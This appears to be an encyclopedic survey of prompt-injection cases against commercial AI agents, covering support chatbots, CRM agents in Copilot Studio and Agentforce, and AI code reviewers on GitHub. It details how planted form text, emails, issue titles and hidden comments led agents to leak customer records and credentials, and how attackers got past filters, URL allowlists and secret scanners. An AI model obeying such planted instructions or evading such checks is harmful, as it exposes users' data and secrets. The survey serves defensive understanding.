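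More recently, people have tried to use the general-purpose models behind companies' support chats for tasks that have nothing to do with the company, which pays for every answer. The most solid reports are about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Fast Company reported in April 2026 that users had been getting around its restrictions since late 2025. It also reported that Reddit users had identified the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude and said that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to keep conversations on shopping. The trade publication CIO reproduced the misuse. Circulating examples showed the bot writing a short program and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CX Foundation (2026), a publication about customer service, noted on 24 March that Amazon had not yet tightened the bot's restrictions.

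Fast Company also describes tests in which Rufus listed places to get dangerous chemicals and suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol. Those answers are failures of the model's safety rules, whereas giving someone a free recipe only uses a little of Amazon's computing power.

Two similar stories spread in the spring of 2026, and at least part of what circulated was probably fake. In one, McDonald's support assistant supposedly corrected code, making a paid Claude subscription unnecessary. All the posts used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. The denial is plausible, but it comes from an unnamed person, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

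The other story was about Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. In March 2026, a widely shared picture showed Pepper writing code. Chipotle's spokeswoman Sally Evans told CIO that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. CIO messaged the apparent original poster, got no reply, and called the example unconfirmed. CX Foundation treated it as real.

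Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from June 2026, casts doubt on the denial. It reports that Pepper did answer programming questions and that a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the website's chat communicated with its server. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, built that connection into a programming tool so that people could use Chipotle's bot without visiting its website. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its product to prevent this.

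If Gizmodo is right, Evans's broader statement about Pepper's abilities was wrong, or had become wrong by the time the developers built their tools. The picture from March could still have been fake. Gizmodo names the people involved and their public code, which is better evidence than a screenshot, but much of its account comes from developers who enjoyed the attention. The available evidence doesn't prove either that the Chipotle incident was a hoax or that it happened as the viral picture showed.

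Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought merely chatting off topic was unlikely to be a crime under US computer fraud law. One compared it to taking too many free supermarket cheese samples. They saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's public invitation to do the same to other companies' bots. Companies can limit the cost of off-topic chats by capping the length and number of answers per user, if the server enforces the cap and not just the chat window.

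### When a company answers for its chatbot

If a chatbot promises something the company never meant to offer, the customer may still have a claim. The usual example, which involved no attack, is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and did not get the reduction.

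In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, the customer, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot told people. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

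Under the ruling, a business is responsible for a statement on its website only if it was careless and the customer's reliance was reasonable. Fast Company overstates this when it summarises the ruling as making a business fully responsible for every statement on its site. A customer who has ordered a bot to agree with everything, for example, can hardly claim to have reasonably believed its offer of a car for a dollar. Rivers did not have to consider whether a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. He also did not establish that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model, since the airline gave him no information about how it worked.

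In a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) regards the case as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that people had programmed in advance. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning could matter for the planted discount code in De Ceukelaire's demonstration. The attacker who wrote the forum comment would have no claim, but an honest customer who bought something because the support agent quoted the code would be in much the same position as Moffatt. The company would have to explain why its agent presented a stranger's comment as company policy.

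## Customer records leaked through forms and emails

An attacker can plant a discount code by leaving text where an agent will read it later. The same method can expose a company's customer records. Three security companies demonstrated this against products from Microsoft and from Salesforce, a leading seller of CRM software. Zenity used an email, Noma Security used a web form, and Capsule Security used two other forms. In each case, an outsider without a password wrote a message, and an agent sent company records to a place the outsider controlled. No company is known to have lost data this way.

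### An inbox that accepted mail from anyone

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents with little or no programming. Microsoft promoted it on YouTube with examples that included a customer service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the agent as dealing with customers on its own and searching internal knowledge bases and data systems. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, built and attacked a simplified replica, so the test did not touch McKinsey's agent or anyone's real data.

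The agent's job was to read a customer's request, fill in missing details and forward it to the right representative. Zenity's replica of McKinsey's agent, described in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), had a file listing which employee handled which customer account and a tool that fetched customer records from Salesforce. Salesforce replaced the several databases that McKinsey's agent used. Any email to the inbox started the agent, which sent its own email without an employee seeing it first.

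Zenity's researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. They then sent another email that asked for the contents of the account file by name and gave their own address as the recipient. The agent complied within seconds. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that a single email could have carried about 100. The researchers then asked in the same way for the account records in Salesforce and received dozens of them in full.

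The agent sent as many records as fitted into one email, which Sharbat describes as the theft of the "entire" CRM. An attacker would presumably have had to repeat the request to get the rest of a large database, but that is fairly easy when the agent answers every message automatically.

The agent wrongly trusted an incoming email that was written to look like a correction to the operator's instructions. The damage also depended on the design of the email tool, which let the model choose any recipient. An agent that forwards requests to colleagues only needs to email colleagues. If the tool had accepted only the addresses in the account file, the agent could still have been tricked into sending records to the wrong employee, but not to an outsider.

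Sharbat recommends listing the exact addresses whose emails may start the agent. This suits an agent that serves a known group of people, but a customer service desk has to accept email from strangers. The list also offers little protection if the software accepts the displayed sender address without verifying it, as some agents in De Ceukelaire's tests did.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, and paid an $8,000 bounty after rating the flaw critical. Microsoft did not tell Zenity what the fix was, but Zenity inferred from its own tests that it was mainly a classifier, a program meant to detect injected instructions and block them before they reach the agent. After the fix, the emails from the demonstration no longer worked.

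Sharbat doubts that this fix will protect customers for long, because an attacker can reword the request, change its tone or translate it. He compares the fix to adding one more sample to a list of known malware. In July 2025 this was a prediction, since he did not publish a reworded attack that got past the filter. The prediction is consistent with what David C and Willison say about injection in general, and Capsule's later work on the same product partly supports it.

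An outsider can sometimes get customer records through the chat itself, without sending an email. In December 2025 the security company Tenable built a test agent in Copilot Studio to handle customer requests and gave it restrictive instructions. Tenable's researchers typed requests directly into the chat, and the agent's lookup tool returned other customers' records. Because this was direct injection, it did not test the protection against hostile emails, but it showed that an agent's instructions are no substitute for limiting what the lookup tool can read.

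Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of talks at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2025. The researchers did not report attacking them. Some may have had the same tools as the replica, while others may have answered questions from a public product catalogue and had nothing worth stealing. The figure is best read as a count of agents that strangers could write to rather than of vulnerable companies.

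Zenity has a commercial reason to make such findings sound alarming. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's report sobering reading for anyone planning to introduce Copilot agents.

### ForcedLeak and a web domain that had lapsed

The attacker's email started the agent in Zenity's demonstration, but in Noma's the attacker's text had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question, possibly weeks later.

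Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with its CRM. Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their website where visitors can ask about a product. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a lead, the CRM's record of a possible customer. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw that Noma named ForcedLeak affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

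The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) puts the field's limit at about 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. Salesforce stores the text as part of the lead. When an employee later asks the agent about that lead, the agent reads the description, follows its instructions and looks up information about other leads. Dataconomy (2025) reports that in Noma's proof of concept this information included the other leads' email addresses.

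To get the data out, the injected text told the agent to end its answer with an image and to write the stolen information into the image's web address. To display the image, the employee's browser requests it from the server named in the address, without the employee having to click on anything. The request contains the full address, so whoever runs the server can read the stolen information in its logs.

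Salesforce had anticipated this kind of leak. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce's pages carried a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load material from. An image on an unknown server would not have loaded. But the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought that domain for $5, and the browser then sent the information to Noma's server because the list allowed it.

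The agent treated a stranger's answer on a form as an instruction. Separately, the browser treated a domain as safe because of who had once owned it, although a domain name identifies only its current holder. The second mistake is an old one in web security and has nothing to do with language models, but without it Noma would have needed another way to get the data out. Willison calls the case a classic example of the lethal trifecta.

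Dataconomy relays a comparison with cross-site scripting, a long-known attack in which someone stores program code on a website, for instance in a comment, and the browsers of later visitors run it. In both cases, the harmful text stays in a database until an honest user opens it. A web developer can convert the special characters in a comment so that the browser displays the code instead of running it, but nobody has a similar conversion for a sentence that a language model might follow as an instruction.

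News reports cited a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for ForcedLeak on CVSS, the security industry's usual scale. According to Dataconomy, Noma assigned the score itself. CVSS has fixed criteria, such as whether the attacker needs an account and what kind of harm results, but applying them involves judgement, and a company that sells protection benefits from a high score.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun enforcing its Trusted URLs list for Agentforce and its Einstein assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes the same two measures. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

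Recovering the domain closed the route that Noma had used. Enforcing Trusted URLs was a broader fix, since it applied to any unapproved web address an agent might put in its output. A Salesforce spokesperson told Hackread that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs" and described prompt injection as a complex and evolving area. An agent could still follow a stranger's instructions in a lead, as long as the result did not leave through an unapproved web address.

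Hackread also repeats advice that companies search their existing leads for unusual submissions. The patch did not delete any malicious text planted earlier, and that text could work again if there were another way to send data out.

### ShareLeak

Capsule found two such vulnerabilities, one at each vendor, and published both on 15 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that the company launched publicly the same day. Capsule's product checks an agent's actions before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. The two discoveries served as advertising for the launch, which is a reason to read Capsule's account of the vendors' fixes carefully.

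ShareLeak is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies can use to build an agent that processes forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within an organisation. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attacker put instructions in an ordinary form field, such as the comments field. Copilot Studio joined this text to the agent's own instructions, and the model treated the attacker's text as instructions from the operator. The agent then searched the connected SharePoint lists for customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers and emailed them to the attacker.

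Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the agent emailed the data anyway. Sharbat had predicted a different failure, in which attackers would find wording that the filter didn't catch. Flagging a request protects the records only if the software also halts the agent until someone has investigated.

Many companies also use data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing messages and files for confidential material. According to Claw Times, a website that summarises reporting by VentureBeat, it did not react because the agent used its normal Outlook connection and the system classed the email as authorised. The email was authorised in the sense that the company had given the agent permission to send email, but nobody had specified to whom or on whose behalf, which makes this another case of the confused deputy.

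Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. It appeared in the public register as CVE-2026-21520 a week later (Tenable, *CVE-2026-21520*, 2026). Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to register a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents. Microsoft had previously registered EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Registration helps customers even when they have no fix to install, because they can learn from it that their agents were exposed and when the exposure ended.

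MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* less helpfully classifies the flaw as command injection, which has a reliable fix in conventional software. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection applies here too.

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a score of 7.5, rated its severity "critical" and recorded it as not exploited, according to the assessment reproduced in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026). An attacker needed no account and no help from a user. Microsoft counted a serious loss of confidentiality but no possibility of altering data or disrupting the service. ForcedLeak scored almost two points higher, although the consequences were similar, since both flaws let a stranger read customer data. Because Noma scored ForcedLeak and Microsoft scored ShareLeak, the difference is poor evidence that ShareLeak was less dangerous.

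It is unclear whether Microsoft's patch was complete. Claw Times says Capsule's "critical finding" was that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but the details in the article don't support this. They describe a test in which the agent sent the data even though Microsoft's mechanisms had flagged the request, and nothing in the article indicates that the test took place after 15 January. CSO Online describes the same result and then reports that Microsoft patched the flaw, without mentioning any later leak.

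A leak through the patched software is therefore possible but unconfirmed. To confirm it, Capsule would have to show that the original attack, or a close variant, still works on the patched service. The broader claim that patching one attack does not protect Copilot Studio from others is much easier to defend, and Zenity's and Capsule's findings within a year of each other support it.

### PipeLeak and the question of who configures the agent

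PipeLeak, the second flaw Capsule found, was in Agentforce and, like ForcedLeak, began with a public lead form. An outsider submitted a lead that contained instructions, and an employee later asked the agent to review it. The agent then retrieved other leads and emailed them to the outsider. CSO Online reports that the agent could collect many records at once, and Claw Times reports that Capsule found no limit on how much it could collect.

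Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak did not prevent PipeLeak. The fix, Trusted URLs, controls the web addresses in an agent's output, but PipeLeak instead sent data through the email action that the agent had been given for its work.

According to Capsule, Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but said the way the data got out was "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to confirm an agent's actions, which would have given that person a chance to stop the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real problem was insecure default settings.

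Both companies are partly right. As Salesforce says, an agent without an email action, or with a confirmation step, would not have silently sent the records. But many customers keep the default settings, and a company that adds a contact form to its website has little reason to suspect that someone could use the form to give its CRM agent commands. Capsule's complaint about manual approval is weaker. An employee already talking to the agent can confirm an email in a few seconds, and Capsule has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells the automated alternative.

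Salesforce later moved towards Capsule's view of the defaults. After VentureBeat's article appeared, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents' email actions now required human confirmation by default. When Capsule published, Salesforce had not entered PipeLeak in the public register or issued an advisory, so customers who wanted to know whether their own agents had been exposed had to rely on the press.

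The new default should work better than the confirmation in ServiceNow's sample agent, which asked the impostor to confirm. The person who submitted the lead is no longer present when the agent acts, so the agent asks a real employee, who may wonder why reviewing one lead requires an email to a stranger. The employee can notice this only if the recipient and contents are visible. An agent that runs unattended, like Zenity's replica, would have to wait for a person or do without email.

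### Why closing one exit left the others open

Zenity had already shown in August 2025 that an attacker could intercept a company's emails to its customers without making the agent send anything. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration against Salesforce Einstein that used Web-to-Case, which turns submissions to a form on a company's website into support cases. The researchers planted instructions in a case. When an employee asked Einstein about open cases, it replaced the email addresses of all the company's contacts with addresses on a mail server that the attacker controlled. Emails from staff to customers would then have gone to the attacker, who could read and forward them.

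Neither a list of trusted web addresses nor a confirmation step for emails sent by the agent helps against this attack, because it changes a record and employees then send the emails as part of their normal work. The attack worked only if a company had enabled a particular ready-made action, so not every user of Einstein was exposed. The researchers found hundreds of suitable forms through Google searches, but as with the Copilot Studio agents, finding a form does not prove that the system behind it is vulnerable. Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, gave no date for a fix, and closed the report.

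Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* covers the newest case, SalesBleed, a set of flaws that Zenity published on 24 September 2026. Zenity again put instructions in a Web-to-Lead submission, and the Agentforce agent that processed the lead looked up company names and the sizes of sales deals. This time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a name. If a name contains stolen information, the lookup alone can deliver that information to whoever runs the domain's DNS server.

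After ForcedLeak, Salesforce introduced the Trusted URLs rule, which was supposed to strip untrusted addresses from the agent's output. Zenity found a way around it and reported the flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August. Within a year, researchers had used the same form to attack Agentforce three times, taking data out through an image, an email and a directory lookup.

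| Demonstration | Where the outsider wrote | What the agent could read | How the data left | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica, 2025 | Email to a customer service inbox | Account file and Salesforce records | Email to any address | Filter for injected text, as far as Zenity could tell |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public lead form | Leads in the CRM | Image address on a lapsed domain | Domain secured, Trusted URLs enforced |
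| ShareLeak, 2026 | SharePoint form | Customer data in SharePoint lists | Email through Outlook | Patch on Microsoft's servers |
| PipeLeak, 2026 | Public lead form | Leads in the CRM, in bulk | Email | Human confirmation by default for email actions |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | Public lead form | Sales accounts in the CRM | Directory lookup | Gap in Trusted URLs closed |

The fixes in the last column work at two points in the attack. Filters are meant to keep hostile text from reaching the model, but they have to catch every wording an attacker can think of. Restrictions on how data can leave are more dependable, because ordinary software enforces them however the text is worded. But they cover only the routes that somebody has thought of, and each useful function a company adds to its agent may create another.

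No vendor is reported to have changed the agent's permission to read, which is the middle of the chain. An agent reviewing one lead mostly needs that lead. If the lookup tool returned nothing else during the review, a successful injection would give the attacker only the text they had typed into the form. But this rule would prevent employees from asking which of this month's leads look most promising, because the agent has to read many records written by strangers to answer. For such questions, the software could let the agent read widely but disable its email and its ability to display outside images until it finishes the answer. The section "What limits the damage" discusses similar designs.

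According to CSO Online, Capsule recommends least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs), strict control of outgoing email, and filters that separate data from instructions. A company that can adopt only some of these measures would do better to start with least privilege.

### Demonstrations that databases list as leaks

Data leaked only in Capsule's own tests, but some public databases give the impression that criminals carried out these attacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) is its entry on Capsule's findings. The entry's AI-generated summary refers to "the incidents", though it also correctly describes a security company's discovery of vulnerabilities. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents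 do not represent its official views.

The monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, and a demonstration without victims is a hazard. An accurate title would describe flaws that could have led to leaks. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, likewise lists CVE-2026-21520 as an AI security incident in *Copilot Studio Leak*, although Microsoft recorded the flaw as not exploited. A count of attacks based on such entries would include researchers' tests. Criminals did steal Salesforce data from many companies in 2025, but they used stolen access tokens (see "Salesloft Drift and CodeRabbit: one vendor's keys to many companies").

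The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a theft of this kind would leave few obvious signs. The agent has permission to read the records and send the email, and an image request looks like thousands of others. Companies can still look for the attacker's instructions, which would normally remain in the lead, case or inbox where they arrived. Logs of tool calls, if the company keeps them, would also show whether an agent had opened hundreds of records to answer a question about one.

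## AI code reviewers that leaked credentials and private code

An AI code reviewer on a public project reads text from strangers, much as a CRM agent reads web forms, and it often runs where it can access the project's credentials. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers got code reviewers, and related agents that sort issues or write code, to leak access tokens and private source code. These were demonstrations, but attackers exploited a similar weakness in the coding tool Cline in February 2026 (see "The Cline package compromise and other real attacks on repository bots").

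### When GitHub gives credentials to a stranger's job

Outside contributors normally cannot write to a project's repository, so they make their own copy, called a fork, change the code there and open a pull request from it. GitHub gives a job started by such a pull request a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. According to a note in GitHub's *Update events-that-trigger-workflows.md*, this is to protect public repositories from malicious users. According to RunsOn, which sells workflow runners, a pull request from a branch of the original repository gets the usual token and secrets because its author already has write access.

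This rule prevents an AI code reviewer on the project's own workflow runner from starting when a stranger opens a pull request, because the key it needs to use the model is itself a secret. Maintainers can get around this with a different trigger, `pull_request_target`. Jobs started this way run with "elevated trust", according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. They receive the original repository's token and secrets, like jobs that only the project's collaborators can start. The Hacker News reports that they also start without anyone's approval.

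The guide awesome-copilot's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026) sets out what each kind of job receives, although a project can narrow the token's permissions further:

| What starts the job | Who can start it | Token | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code pushed to the repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| Pull request from a branch of the same repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
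| Pull request from a fork, ordinary trigger | Anyone | Read only | No |
| Pull request from a fork, `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

A job that reads a stranger's text can have access to credentials in two other situations. First, administrators of a private repository can choose to send secrets and write tokens to jobs started from forks. Second, the rule for forks doesn't apply to issues and comments, which anyone with an account can usually write on a public project. Issues and comments start the workflow stored in the project's own repository, and that workflow can use the project's secrets.

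GitHub has twice made `pull_request_target` safer. Since 8 December 2025, it has always taken the workflow file from the project's default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Before that, a pull request aimed at an old branch could start an outdated workflow with a flaw that the maintainers had since fixed. In June 2026, GitHub changed the standard component that copies code onto the runner. In `pull_request_target` jobs, it now refuses to fetch code from a fork unless the maintainers add a setting with "unsafe" in its name (GitHub, 2026). GitHub chose the name so that people reviewing the workflow would notice the setting.

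Neither change stops prompt injection, because both address attacks in which a privileged job runs a stranger's code. Prompt injection only requires the model to read the attacker's text, and GitHub sends the job a pull request's title and description when the pull request is opened. An AI reviewer can also request the proposed changes from GitHub's servers without copying the fork onto the runner.

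### Comment and Control

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three companies' agents. He had worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* also reports. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces Guan's own account from his web page. He named the attack Comment and Control, after "command and control", the usual term for the servers through which criminals direct hacked computers. The attacker needed no such server because both the instructions and the stolen credentials passed through GitHub.

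The first target, Claude Code Security Review, is a component from Anthropic that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title unfiltered into the prompt and put no limits on the tools Claude could use. Claude also inherited the job's environment variables, named settings that an operating system passes to a program and that often contain keys. Guan put instructions in a title. Claude carried them out and presented the output as a security finding, which the component posted as a comment on the pull request. The comment contained the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token.

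The same output appeared in the job's log. Guan points out that maintainers rarely read such logs, so an attacker could get the credentials from the log without leaving anything in the public conversation.

Anthropic classed the flaw as critical, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 bounty. It also replied that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That position is reasonable if a company reviews only its own employees' changes, but harder to defend for a security product whose prompt includes a title that a stranger may have written. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys and added a warning to the documentation. Guan says another common command reveals the same information. He recommends listing permitted commands instead of forbidden ones, since reviewing code rarely requires more than a few.

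Google's Gemini CLI Action, the second target, answers and sorts issues. Its prompt included the issue's title, text and comments. According to a report by The Register, copied by ThreatCluster, the researchers added a false section, labelled as trusted, after the genuine additional material, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions. The model could not reliably distinguish the false label from a real one. Gemini posted the project's Gemini key in a public comment on the issue. Google paid $1,337.

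GitHub's Copilot Agent, the third target, writes code instead of reviewing it. A maintainer assigns it an issue, and it makes the changes and opens a pull request. The attacker therefore had to wait for a maintainer to assign the issue, whereas the other two agents could start automatically when someone opened a pull request or an issue. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but the agent receives, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request. De Ceukelaire had used the same difference between what a person sees and what the agent receives against employees who approve emails.

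GitHub had also surrounded this agent with three protections that do not depend on the model, and Guan got past all of them:

- A filter removed credentials from the environment of the commands that the agent ran. However, other programs on the same machine still had them, and the agent's commands could inspect those programs.
- A scanner checked the agent's changes for credentials before they were uploaded. It looked for the characters with which GitHub's tokens begin, so it did not recognise them once the agent had encoded the text.
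- A firewall limited which websites the agent could contact. It had to permit GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there.

The agent saved the encoded credentials in a file and added that file to its pull request, where the attacker could download it. The credentials included a GitHub token, a personal access token and a token for the Copilot service.

GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk and that it could not reproduce the leak. Guan then analysed the agent's code and showed that GitHub had written the filter specifically to prevent such a leak. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500. It said it was exploring ways to restrict access further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* mentions GitHub's plans from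 March 2026 for secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for workflow runners in general.

All three companies paid bug bounties, but none published a security advisory or entered the flaw in the public register, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. This matters more for workflow components than for a service like Copilot Studio, which Microsoft can repair for everyone at once. Many projects pin a component to one version to keep malicious updates out of their workflow. Those projects keep the flaw until they learn that they need to update, which they can do from an advisory. For example, an entry in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, covers a different leak in Anthropic's main component for running Claude Code on GitHub. It lists the repaired version and states that only projects that pinned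 the component still have to update.

A Register commentary, also copied by ThreatCluster, complains that AI companies describe flaws in their own products as expected behaviour. It concedes that vendors could not completely fix prompt injection even if they wanted to. Although vendors can't guarantee that the model will ignore a hostile title, they still control whether it can read the keys. Anthropic makes this point about sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running programs, in general advice on its engineering pages: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

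It is unclear how many projects were exposed. Guan acknowledges that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so the attack on the security reviewer worked for outsiders only where maintainers had relaxed that rule. The severity score describes the attack's effect on such a project, so it doesn't indicate how many projects were exposed.

### PromptPwnd and the number of exposed projects

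Four months earlier, the security company Aikido had looked for the same weakness in companies' workflow files. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) reports that Aikido found the unsafe pattern at at least five companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US corporations by revenue. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the findings on 4 December 2025.

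In this pattern, a stranger's text goes into the prompt of an agent that has a powerful token or key and can run commands or publish on GitHub. The pattern is close to the dangerous workflow that Griffiths describes. Aikido saw it in workflows with Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference.

Aikido found the mistake at five companies, so it was not confined to hobby projects. But Aikido doesn't report how many companies it examined, so the count can't be used to estimate how common the mistake was. It also says that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route for an attack, and that a few could be exploited only by people who already had permissions in the project. Aikido believes many more companies are affected, based on what it calls early indicators, and it sells a scanner that detects such workflows.

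A risky workflow file also doesn't prove that a leak occurred. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated jobs on code hosts, lists the factors that decide the outcome in practice: whether the agent's sandbox exposes environment variables, whether network rules let data out, where the job stores its token, and what that token permits. Two projects using the same agent and prompt can therefore have different results.

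Aikido carried out the attack in one case, using test credentials and a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository, where an agent sorted incoming issues. The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change code. It could also edit issues, as its work required. The researchers submitted an issue that ended with text disguised as additional instructions from the project. The agent then replaced the text of the issue with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. In a public project, any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

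Google's developers had passed the issue's text to the job as an environment variable, which protects against an older attack in which a stranger's text becomes part of a command. The text still ended up in the prompt, where this precaution had no effect.

Claude Code's and Codex's workflow components have a safer default: they run only for users with write access to the project. Maintainers can remove this restriction by allowing all users, through the setting `allowed_non_write_users` for Claude Code and `allow-users` for Codex. They might understandably do so because an agent that sorts issues is of little use if it can't process issues from the public. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code, an outsider who could start such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged token. Codex also limits what the agent can do on the machine, and maintainers would have to weaken that protection as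 well.

Aikido calls its work the first confirmed demonstration of its kind in real workflows, and Guan calls his the first public demonstration of one pattern across three vendors' agents. The claims are compatible if read narrowly. Aikido had already described the common pattern in December, but it published a complete attack on only one product.

### A check that trusted a name

RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found a way around the restriction to people with write access in claude-code-action, Anthropic's general component for running Claude Code in GitHub workflows. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how the component checked the permissions of whoever had opened an issue or pull request, but exempted any account whose name ended in "[bot]".

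GitHub gives such names to GitHub Apps, programs that act under their own identity. Anyone can create an app, install it on a repository of their own, and use it to open an issue on any public project. The exception seemed sensible because administrators install apps on their repositories deliberately, but a project's administrators may never have approved the app that opened an issue there.

Once past the check, RyotaK could steer Claude with an issue containing what looked like an error message. Claude responded by running commands that revealed the job's environment variables, then wrote the variables into the issue. They included credentials that the job could use to prove its identity to other services. Anthropic's server exchanges this proof for a token that allows changes to the project's code, so an attacker could have obtained such a token.

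By default, the component could read and write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic also used it in the component's own repository, where an attacker could have changed its code and reached every project that used the altered version. RyotaK made only a test commit, and there is no report that anyone else used this bypass.

RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The component now rejects apps unless the maintainers allow them. It already had such a check for when people call Claude by name, but not for when a workflow starts Claude automatically.

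RyotaK reported a second problem on 17 January. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any user start the agent, and many projects had copied it. Claude published a summary of its work on a page that anyone could open, and an outsider could get Claude to include the job's token in that summary. The token could only edit issues, but an attacker could use it to change an issue that a trusted person had just written, before Claude read it. A second, more powerful workflow would then process the attacker's text as if the trusted person had written it.

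Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that add labels. RyotaK argues that this advice was still too lenient, because every such workflow also holds the key used to pay for the model.

Anthropic switched off the public summary by default, removed sensitive environment variables from the commands Claude runs, and made the component ignore text edited after the workflow starts. These fixes are in version 1.0.94, as The Hacker News also reports. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total. The scores are a poor guide to which flaw should worry a maintainer more, because Anthropic had scored Guan's finding higher even though RyotaK's could have spread from Anthropic's own repository to other companies' projects.

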